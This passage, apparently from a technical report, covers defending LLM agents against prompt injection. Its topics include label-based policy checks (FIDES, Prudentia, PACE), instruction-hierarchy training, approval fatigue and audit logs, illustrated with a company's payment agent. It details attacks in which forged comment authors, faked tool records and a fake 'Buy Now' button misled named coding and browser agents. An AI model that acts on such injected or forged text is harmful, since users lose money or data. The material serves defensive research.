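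The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each planner completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
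| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner. The advantage was 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. With GPT-4o, FIDES did not have this advantage on travel tasks, because the policy allows many travel tools even in an untrusted conversation. The basic planner could use those tools freely, while FIDES relied on hidden variables that GPT-4o often handled badly.

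Costa and colleagues also report that, with the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery causes a loss of only 6.3% of tasks with o1. The table shows a loss of 23.7 points with GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded both, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current agent's performance. But the smaller loss with o1 suggests that much of the loss came from how the model handled variables.

### How often a person must be asked

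Comparing 50.0% with 84.3% is a little unfair to FIDES. The lower figure is for an agent that gets no human help at all. The higher one is for an agent with no protection, and a careful company would make a person approve that agent's consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals. Their first measure, the human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. Their second is the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

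$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share completed with no approvals.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and the policies. Before it reveals a hidden variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the text and which tool calls will follow. It can also prompt the user to endorse the text instead of approving each later call. If an email contains ten small jobs that all need trusted decisions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

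These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, the most recent model they tested:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and policy checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, while FIDES needed more than one for every two. But the gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approval (42.5% against 50.3%), apparently because a weak model can't make good use of the extra information. Prudentia also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per task in the banking tasks with GPT-4o, about ten times as much as the basic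 agent with labels.

Fewer approvals aren't automatically safer. If a user endorses the email with ten jobs but overlooks an instruction in the seventh, the system will run that instruction without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assumed a user who approves legitimate calls and stops malicious ones, so their experiments can't measure how often this would happen.

No attack succeeded against Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and the agent needed no approvals. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted a basic agent, depending on the model and the site. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

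Zhong and colleagues also reduce the number of questions, using a second model or a small neural network to estimate which parts of the conversation matter for the next call and hiding the rest. Their system asks the user only if the labels on the remaining parts don't satisfy the policy. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%. As with Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a wrong estimate can spoil the task but can't let hidden text influence the call.

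*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent design, also takes account of the user's request, turning it into a permission with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. A request to pay one invoice would permit one payment within those limits, and a second payment would exceed them even if its label looked acceptable. The system also traces whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced a tool call.

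Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion was at most three points lower than an undefended agent's. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that most of the security came from checking effects against the request.

The formal guarantee covers a stricter version than the one tested, though. The tested version can restore a call that the tracing step had blocked. In a small test with attacks adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

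### When a score is high enough

To decide whether the carrier's delivery notice is reliable enough to act on, the company has to compare the carrier's score with the harm an error would cause.

Let $p$ be the probability that the source is right, $B$ the gain from acting if it is right, and $C$ the loss from acting if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is worth more than that on average when

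$$pB - (1-p)C > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose paying the invoice promptly earns a discount of 50 euros, but the company loses all 18,000 euros if it pays for goods that never arrive. The threshold is 18,000/18,050, or 0.9972. The carrier's score is only 0.923, so paying on such notices would lose an average of about 1,340 euros each time. Now suppose the agent only tells a colleague that the goods have arrived, which saves 2 euros' worth of time if true and wastes 5 euros' worth if false. The threshold is 5/7, or 0.714, so the same notice is reliable enough for this action.

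A score of 0.923 means odds of 12 to 1 that the notice is right, so the company can accept a possible loss of up to 12 times the gain, which is 600 euros for a gain of 50. A careful estimate of the loss can change the decision. If a false notice usually means that the goods arrive two days late and the company loses 300 euros, the threshold falls to 0.857 and the payment can go ahead.

With the uniform prior, a carrier would need 360 correct notices in a row to exceed the higher threshold of 0.9972. Even then, the score would not protect against a stolen login.

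The company doesn't have to choose between paying blindly and not paying. For 20 euros, someone can walk to the warehouse and look. Let $k$ be the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Checking first and then paying only if the goods are there is worth $pB - k$. This beats doing nothing when $p > k/B$, and it beats paying blindly when $(1-p)C > k$. The check therefore pays when

$$\frac{k}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{C}$$

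For the invoice, checking first is worthwhile at any score between 0.4 and 0.9989. At 0.923, it is worth about 26 euros per notice. The option to check also raises the score required for paying without checking from 0.9972 to 0.9989. For the message to a colleague, a 20 euro check is never worthwhile, because the company could gain at most 2 euros.

The payment policy can now combine labels and scores. The code below assumes that the payment tool receives the account number as a reference to a stored value, so the number keeps the register's label.

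```python
def check_payment(call, delivery_score):
    if not call.account.writers <= PURCHASING_STAFF:
        return "refuse"   # staff must phone the supplier
    if call.decision == "untrusted" or call.amount == "untrusted":
        return "ask"      # the finance manager
    if delivery_score < 0.9989:
        return "ask"      # someone looks in the warehouse
    return "allow"
```

For an account number from an email, the program stops at the first test and never reaches the delivery score.

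### Cars that keep their distance

Refusing a payment is a safe default, but a moving car has no equivalent, because it has to choose a speed whether it uses a message or ignores it. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for junctions without traffic lights that is intended to be safe in either case.

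A roadside coordinator collects each car's reported position and speed and tells cars which others to follow or let pass. It also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every car. The score rises when the car's reports fit the laws of motion, the rules of the junction and what other cars detect, and falls much faster when they don't.

Normally, a car has to keep its distance only from the one directly ahead in its lane. If $x_p$ is the position of the car ahead, $x_i$ and $v_i$ are the following car's own position and speed, $\varphi$ is a reaction time and $\Delta$ is a minimum gap, the rule is

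$$x_p - x_i \geq \varphi v_i + \Delta$$

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres, the car must stay 20 metres behind the car ahead. If the trust score of the car ahead is below a threshold, the coordinator also applies the rule to the next car in front, and so on until it reaches a trusted car. It does the same for cars that will cross the path at each merging point.

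This protects against an attacker who registers cars that don't exist. A fake car could report a position ahead of a real car, and a follower that watched only the fake one might then drive into the real one. Because the follower keeps its distance from both, it is also safe if the suspicious car turns out to be real, so a wrong score wastes space and time instead of causing a crash.

A fake car that claims to be standing still could cause long delays, so the coordinator can also change the order in which cars pass. Ahmad and colleagues report that this shortened journeys in simulated attacks. They also prove that every car still has a permissible manoeuvre at the moment the coordinator adds the extra distance rules. The safety claim depends on the coordinator being honest and on attackers not trying to cause collisions with their own cars.

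The same idea could apply to some of the purchasing agent's work. If a delivery notice is in doubt, the agent can prepare the payment and reserve the money while it waits for the warehouse to confirm the delivery. This does little harm whether the notice is true or false.

### Approval fatigue

A policy that often returns "ask" depends on a person reading each question, but people who are asked constantly may start to approve without reading. Microsoft gives this as a reason to move away from routine approval, and Zhong and colleagues make the same objection to OpenAI's custom GPTs, which asked users to confirm every tool call. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies of people who stopped paying attention to security warnings. None of the three measured this effect in people who supervise agents.

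The warehouse check is worth 26 euros per notice if it never fails. If the person clicks "approve" without looking for 2% of the false notices, the expected loss from the resulting payments is about 28 euros per notice, and the company would do better to wait than to rely on the check.

One option is to ask less often, which should help people stay alert. If every attack still triggers a question, cutting routine questions from 52.0 to 7.3 makes each remaining question about seven times as likely to concern an attack, though most will still concern harmless actions.

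The questions can also be improved. Microsoft's dialogs can show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. For a payment, the dialog should show the proposed account beside the one in the register. Ordinary code should fetch both values, because an attacker could write part of the question if the model summarized them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such dialogs to future work, so there is little evidence yet about which ones people read.

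Removing approvals also removes a safeguard against ordinary mistakes. A policy check doesn't detect that the model has misunderstood a request or paid the same invoice twice, since both payments may come from a trusted conversation and use a trusted account number. A company that removes an approval because the labels make it unnecessary for security should find out whether the approval was also catching errors and, if so, add a check for duplicates.

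### Over-blocking

The opposite complaint is that the checks stop too much legitimate work. The drop from 84.3% to 50.0% with GPT-4o is large enough that many users would switch the protection off. In the cost calculation, the company also loses the 50 euro discount every time the agent declines to act on a true delivery notice.

The GPT-5 results are the strongest evidence against this complaint. Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without any approval, about the same as the 72.3% that the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. So with a capable model that has been given the rules, the checks no longer reduce task completion much on this benchmark. A refusal also needn't end the task. In FIDES, the model is notified that a call violated the policy and can then try another way to do the job.

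Some of the blocked tasks should stay blocked unless a person intervenes. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES refuses the payment once the file has made the conversation untrusted. The benchmark counts this refusal as a failure, but in the purchasing company it would be the correct response to a request to "pay whatever the supplier's email says". The user has let an outsider decide what to pay, perhaps without noticing, and someone with authority over payments should read the email first.

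## Telling the model how far to trust each source

A policy check compares labels but doesn't test whether the text makes sense. A company can also give the model each input's trust level and have the model weigh the input itself. Developers do this by training the model to rank messages by authority, marking each passage with its source, and weighting retrieved documents by credibility.

### Training on an order of authority

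In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by the role of the message that contains them, with system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. They trained a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI has since added developer messages, which rank between system and user messages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, define the rule step by step. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the system message. The acceptable responses after each role are

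$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an instruction would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores it. Suppose the purchasing agent's system message allows payments only to accounts in the register, and an email asks for payment into another account. No response can satisfy both, so the agent ignores the email's request. But if the email asks the agent to copy an outside address on the payment confirmation, and no higher message forbids that, the formula allows it.

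Each training task combines a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a gap for a conflicting message, which an attacker model fills. The attacker tries a message on the current version of the model in training, receives a grade, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. A short Python program grades each response, and responses that pass earn a reward. The program checks only whether the response follows the high-ranked instruction, so the grade is valid whatever the attacker writes.

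A model could also score well by refusing everything that mentions a password. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with these results:

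| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 71% | 66% |

The 100% comes from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks from the dataset and refine their attempts, usually with a bounty of $510 per target. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model reviewed the responses, they succeeded on 7.1%.

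The success rate against the trained model was 0.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 173 attempts. Someone sending emails usually gets less feedback than these attackers did, but emails cost almost nothing. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished defender, and it improved steadily.

Other researchers have changed the training data. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to work out how the instructions relate to each other before it starts the task, but covers only system and user messages. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with tool results and retrieved documents at the bottom. It includes harmless tool content in 70%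 of the training examples that have no conflict at that lowest level, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the presence of tool content as a sign of an attack.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat a high-ranked instruction as a function and lower-ranked text as its input data. For example, if the system message asks for a translation and the user's text asks for a poem, the model should translate the request for a poem. Few real users create such conflicts, but training on them improved the models' behaviour in realistic conflicts.

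This training depends on the program putting each text in the right role. When Claude Code and Codex inserted summaries as user messages, even a perfectly trained model would have trusted web page text in those summaries as much as the user's own messages.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives a procedure for applying its "No Authority" level. The model collects candidate instructions from the spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher level, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Tool results and quoted passages become candidates only with delegated authority. Lower-level text shouldn't affect how the model interprets higher-level rules, so an email shouldn't redefine what the company means by "an approved supplier".

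According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update clarified that, as an exception, models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent repairing a program could follow an error message that recommends installing a missing package. The notes on later updates, the latest from 18 August 2026, mention no change to this. The exception is useful, but it lets the model decide when outside text gains authority, and attackers will try to influence that decision.

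Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also treats instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on the guidance of its principals. Anthropic also asks Claude to trust some sources more than others. Claude may normally rely on the output of a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of an unreliable website.

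Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match its spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well models follow it.

### Marking each passage

When a user pastes an email into a request, the email becomes part of the user message, so roles alone don't show where it came from. Hines and colleagues proposed a method called spotlighting in 2024, in which the program alters the untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and uses the prompt to instruct the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Every part of the passage then shows its origin, whereas a label at the top of a long document may be thousands of words away. The *Model Spec* has a separate content type for untrusted text that could serve the same purpose, though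 OpenAI notes that some of its definitions describe features still in development.

An attacker who knows which characters mark trusted text can type them too. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that avoids this problem. It adds a learned signal for the role to each token's numerical representation, and nobody can type that signal into an email. But the method changes the model itself, so a company that only buys access to a model can't add it.

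Marks also help in ordinary use, as they did in the test by Panthi and colleagues. Guo and colleagues tested related reminders, such as repeating the high-ranked instruction after the untrusted text. These reminders made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. The trained model lost more capability for small gains in robustness, and some of the added measures reduced both. A company should therefore retest its markings whenever it changes models.

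### Weighting documents by credibility

Many systems answer questions by searching a document collection and putting the most relevant passages into the prompt. Credibility can affect the result at several points.

The search program can multiply each passage's relevance by its source's reliability score. A passage with relevance 0.9 from a source scored 0.5 gets 0.45, so it ranks below a passage with relevance 0.6 from a source scored 0.8, which gets 0.48. This changes the model's input, which doesn't include the scores.

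The program can also print each score beside its passage. The model then has to interpret a score such as "reliability 0.7", which Johnson's soldiers did badly. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead reduce the attention weights on less credible passages, so that those passages contribute less to the next word.

Another option is to have the model answer from each source separately and let ordinary code count the votes. For a yes-or-no question with independent sources and no prior reason to favour either answer, the right weight for a source that is correct with probability $r$ is

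$$w = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A source with $r = 0.9$ has a weight of 2.20, and one with $r = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.41. The better source outweighs five of the weaker ones (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). An attacker who can publish six pages that each start at 0.6 could outvote it, even if all six copy the same false claim. The voting program needs the provenance of each page to prevent this, as it did for copied delivery reports.

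As in the earlier example, the best weight also depends on how well the model performs without the source. Credibility weighting therefore suits research questions, where a wrong weight makes an answer somewhat worse. It protects payments poorly, because a low weight still leaves a false account number in the prompt.

### The case for letting the model judge

Suppose the carrier sends two delivery notices, one reporting 40 chairs, as ordered, and the other reporting 400. Both have the same label and score of 0.923, so the policy check can't distinguish them. A model that has read the order can infer that the second is probably wrong. It could also detect that an email about a new bank account contradicts a letter the same supplier sent last week. No label contains this information, and a two-level label also discards much of what the company knows about the sender.

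Many tasks also depend on untrusted text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from a search result, so excluding all untrusted text would make the task impossible. But the same result might contain a request to send a copy to an outsider. Someone or something has to read the text to separate the identifier, which the agent needs for the task, from the request, which would add an action the user never authorised.

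Marchal, Chan and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They expect agents to take over more of the work of evaluating and producing knowledge, and argue that such agents need demonstrated competence at it and technical provenance systems to support them. If they are right, refusing to let models weigh sources can't be a lasting solution.

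The argument is convincing for accidental errors, which usually look odd to someone who knows the context, but a forger can choose a claim that fits the context. The more capable models in Fei and colleagues' tests rarely flagged false data. Even a model with excellent judgement needs to know who wrote what.

### When the source details are false

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can mislead a model about which source a piece of text came from. A tool result mixes details the tool supplies, such as a sender's address, with text anyone can write, such as the body of an email, and separates them with punctuation. In agent data injection, the attacker writes body text that imitates this structure. An ordinary program still finds one email from the attacker, but the model may interpret it as two, the second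 from someone the user trusts. The imitation doesn't need the correct punctuation, because the model infers the likely structure instead of following exact rules as a program does.

The attacker never has to give the agent a new task. The agent does what the user asked, using false facts about who said what. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on agents that people already use:

- **Author of a comment.** A user asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had suggested. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a separate comment by a maintainer, and the agents chose the stranger's command.
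- **Record of earlier work.** The description of a proposed code change imitated the result of a tool call that had fetched harmless code. The same three agents approved the change without reading the real code.
- **Identity of a button.** A product review imitated a button and reused the number of the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser tried to open more reviews and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

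The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider can't predict.

Approval dialogs did little to help. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click an element without identifying it. The coding agents explained their plans but repeated the false details, so the user saw a plausible account of a maintainer's fix. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack is valid, but that nobody had informed his team of any fix. There was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

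Choi and colleagues also tested six models on 157 cases that used simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model, when the data was in JSON, a common text format for structured records. It succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of cases with web page data. Complete imitations of a record worked much better than fragments, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of the JSON cases. All six models date from 2025, so the rates for newer ones may differ.

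### Defences against false source details

To test whole agents, Choi and colleagues added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | The model separates instructions from data | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for instructions in inputs | 50.0% |
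| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Genuine field names carry an unpredictable code | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | An isolated model reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | An interpreter also tracks labels | 23.1% |
| Progent | A policy limits the permitted actions | 22.2% |
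| CaMeL, strict mode | The interpreter also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Older attacks, which inject instructions, succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts against the same agent without added defences. So training on message authority probably works against the problem it targets. But it teaches the model to distinguish commands from data, which doesn't help it spot a false author name, because the name is data. The classifier also failed on false records, detecting none of the 108, though it detected 326 of 935 injected instructions. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one.

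The random codes are a form of source marking in which the program adds six unpredictable characters to each field name and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry them. In the tests on models alone, this cut the attack success rate on JSON to at most 3.0%, even when the attacker guessed the code correctly. On web pages it stopped every attack unless the attacker knew the code, in which case 60% to 100% succeeded. Most of the attacks that still worked on the whole agent added an entry to a list, such as a false transaction, which the agent then included in its total. The codes only slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 86.5% to 83.3%, but they can't be the only protection because some attacks still succeed.

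Stripping the punctuation from untrusted text also blocked most attacks on models alone. But it damaged web links and file paths, and the share of correct answers on web page data fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

CaMeL's normal mode should have done better than 23.1%, but Choi and colleagues reported a bug that lost the labels when the program's isolated model extracted values from a tool result. In strict mode no attack succeeded, so labels outside the model can stop this attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, which is far too few for everyday work. Kolluri and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that a better design can let the agent complete more tasks, but they didn't test that design against false source details.

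### Keep the deciding label outside the prompt

A trust label used to authorize an action must be kept outside the text the model reads. The prompt may include a copy to inform the model, but the policy check must read the original from somewhere neither the model nor an attacker can write to.

Suppose the supplier's email contains what looks like a separate message from the finance manager approving the new bank account. A company whose only safeguard was telling its model to accept approvals from the finance manager could lose 18,000 euros. Under the payment policy described earlier, the label on the email covers all of its text, including the fake message. The account number keeps that label, so the check blocks the payment even if the model accepts the approval as real.

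The same applies to the details a person sees before approving an action, such as the author's name.

Labels that only make the model more careful need less protection, because a forged warning usually just causes a delay. But an attacker could forge a warning about a genuine message in which the finance manager cancels a payment, and the model might then ignore the cancellation. The program should therefore act on cancellations from authenticated users without having the model decide whether to trust them.

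### Using both

The model's judgement and the policy check can work together if the model may stop an action or refer it to a person but can never permit one that the check would refuse. Microsoft's version of FIDES lets the model summarise or classify a stranger's text, but the program prevents the model from posting a public comment. The model should also see the labels, because seeing both the labels and the policies helped GPT-5 complete more tasks without approval in Prudentia than in FIDES.

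*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, a system that also uses models to interpret the text. One model call, kept separate from the agent's conversation, checks each tool result for content that suggests an action, without having to decide whether the content is malicious. If it finds any, SARA records where the suggestion came from and checks later consequential tool calls against the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls. A value that an outsider suggested doesn't gain authority by appearing again. This rule would cover the purchasing agent's note about the supplier's new bank, but only within the same task, because SARA clears its records when a task ends.

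At most 0.63% of attacks succeeded in the four main test settings. SARA's review still depends on a model's interpretation of text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. The company should keep the fixed rule about who could have written the account number.

The model's judgement can also make a reliability score more useful. Suppose the carrier sends 50 delivery notices in a month, 3 of them false, and the model flags 2 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones as doubtful. With the uniform prior, the 43 notices it accepts score 43/45, or 0.956, and the 7 it flags score 6/9, or 0.667. As before, a prompt payment earns 50 euros and a warehouse check costs 20. If a false notice costs 300 euros, a check is worthwhile at scores between 0.4 and 0.933, so only the flagged notices are worth checking.

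Without the model's assessment, every notice scores 0.923, so someone should check all 50. With it, someone needs to check only the 7 that the model flagged, and the average gain per notice rises from about 26 euros to 31. This improvement holds only while the errors are accidental, because a forger who knows the order would write a notice the model would not flag. If a false notice could cost the full 18,000 euros, a score of 0.956 would still be below the required 0.9989, and someone would have to check every delivery.

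## Recording each trust decision

Suppose the payment policy blocks a transfer of 18,000 euros to the account in the supplier's email. Six months later, the supplier claims that the change of bank was genuine and demands interest for late payment. The employee who handles the complaint never saw the email, and the agent's prompt from that day is gone. That employee should be able to work out from the trust record alone what information the system had, which rule it applied and why it blocked the payment.

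### The record of the refused payment

The log should be append-only, so that programs can add entries but can't change old ones. When an email arrives, nobody knows what its label will affect, so the software writes one entry on arrival and a second, linked entry when the policy check runs. Both include a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if anyone alters a single character of it. The table shows both entries for the invented example, with the hash shortened.

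| Field | Entry | What it lets a stranger do |
|---|---|---|
| **On arrival** | | |
| Input identifier and hash | mail-7731; b7e0...42; location of the stored copy | Find the exact text and confirm that nobody has changed it |
| Source | The supplier, according to the email | See whose name the email used |
| Verification | Mail server's check of the sending domain: no result | See that nothing confirmed the name |
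| Level | Untrusted; anyone could have written it | Compare the label with the possible writers |
| Rule and version | Incoming email, version 3 | Apply the same rule again |
| Evidence counts | None for this sender | Tell an unknown sender from a bad one |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:02:11 | Put the events in order |
| **At the policy check** | | |
| Action | Pay 18,000 euros to the account number in mail-7731 | See what the agent tried to do |
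| Labels inherited | Account number: untrusted, from mail-7731 | Trace the number to the email |
| Endorsement | None | See that nobody had confirmed the number |
| Other evidence | Delivery feed: 47 correct, 3 wrong, score 0.923; not used | See what else the system knew |
| Policy outcome | Refused by payment policy, version 7, first test: people outside purchasing could have written the account number | Find the exact reason |
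| Result | Nothing sent to the bank | Rule out a payment |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:14:22 | Match the refusal to other logs |

The entry says "none" under endorsement because, if the field were missing, nobody could tell whether staff had never confirmed the account or the software had failed to save their confirmation. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many other events the log contains.

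When someone does endorse an input, the entry should come from a system the agent doesn't control. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person's prior approval for every outside email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues approvals has none for that recipient and file, so the email violated the policy. In the purchasing company, an endorsement should likewise include the exact account number that staff confirmed and come from the system where they logged in.

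*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents' actions, proposes a useful test of whether a record is complete: a reader should be able to run the authorisation again on the same inputs without seeing the agent's reasoning. For this refusal, the reader needs version 7 of the payment policy, the possible writers of the account number and the list of purchasing staff on 3 March. The staff list is easy to forget, and the company's directory can't be relied on to supply it later because it holds only current staff. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also includes in the record the specific policy clauses behind each decision.

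If the check had allowed the payment, the result field would need more care. Zhang's Agent libOS records the request it is about to make before sending it to an outside service. If a crash hides the outcome, the entry stays "unknown". After a restart, the program may query the service for the outcome, where the service supports that, but it may not treat the request as failed and send it again, which could pay an 18,000 euro invoice twice. Agent libOS also prevents records from serving as permissions, so an old approval in the log can't authorise a new payment.

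### Entries at every transfer

A record reconstructed at the end of a task may be incomplete, because the program may have condensed the conversation and lost the labels by then. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends writing an entry whenever information moves. When the agent reads something, the entry contains the source, labels and hash of each segment. When a model condenses the conversation, the entry lists the identifiers and constraints that the summary kept or dropped. When the agent stores a note, the entry identifies the original segments and any older notes that the new one replaces. When the agent delegates work, the entry includes the labels it passed on and those that came back.

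When several programs write frequent entries to one log at once, some entries can disappear without warning. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66% of entries disappeared with two programs writing and 31.32% with eight. A single program should therefore collect the entries and write them in order.

### The evidence as it stood

The table stores the carrier's counts as well as its score because the score will change. Suppose the company's policy lets the agent pay small invoices based on a notice from any carrier that scores above 0.857. The agent pays one when the carrier has 47 correct notices and 3 wrong ones, a score of 0.923. Then 20 of the carrier's next 50 notices turn out to be wrong, and the score falls to 78/102, or 0.765. A reviewer who looked up the current score would wrongly conclude that the payment broke the policy.

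The error can also hide a real breach. The agent might have paid based on a notice from a carrier that had been right in 3 of 5 notices, which gave it a score of only 0.571. If 92 of the carrier's next 95 notices are correct, its score rises to 0.941, and the earlier payment looks acceptable.

The company should therefore save the counts when it makes the decision, along with the prior and any forgetting factor. If someone later opens the boxes and finds that a notice counted as correct was false, the company should record the correction in a new entry, so that the old one still shows what it knew when it paid.

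The software also changes, so the log in *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, identifies the exact program that evaluated each decision. This keeps an auditor from testing an old decision with a later build. If version 8 of the payment policy has stricter tests, running it on the March payments wouldn't show whether the system followed version 7.

### Four kinds of provenance link

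The record links the email to the account number and the account number to the refused payment. How far a reader can rely on such a link depends on its origin. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, distinguishes four origins.

| Origin | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented: the runtime emits the link as it works | The program logs that it put the email into the prompt | Strong, if the runtime logs honestly |
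| Inferred: a person or model works it out afterwards | An analyst reruns the task without the email, and the account number changes | Depends on the method; needs its own validation |
| Declared: the agent reports it | The agent writes that it took the number from the register | Weak; a claim to check |
| Derived: a program computes it from other links | A program follows the links from an email to a note to a draft payment | No stronger than the links it combines |

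Instrumented links show that the email was in the prompt when the model drafted the payment request, but not that the email changed the draft. Label propagation requires only that the email was in the prompt, so the system can record the inherited label as a fact. A claim that the email caused the payment request relies on an inferred link, which should be presented as inferred.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. For example, the agent's note about the supplier's new bank may have influenced the draft payment without supporting the account number. A diagram that used the same arrow for both relationships would hide this difference.

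Declared links record an agent's stated reasons, which are more text from the model and don't measure the process that produced the action. They are convenient to read because they look like explanations, but a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. An attacker can also influence the explanation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the coding agents repeated false details about a comment's author.

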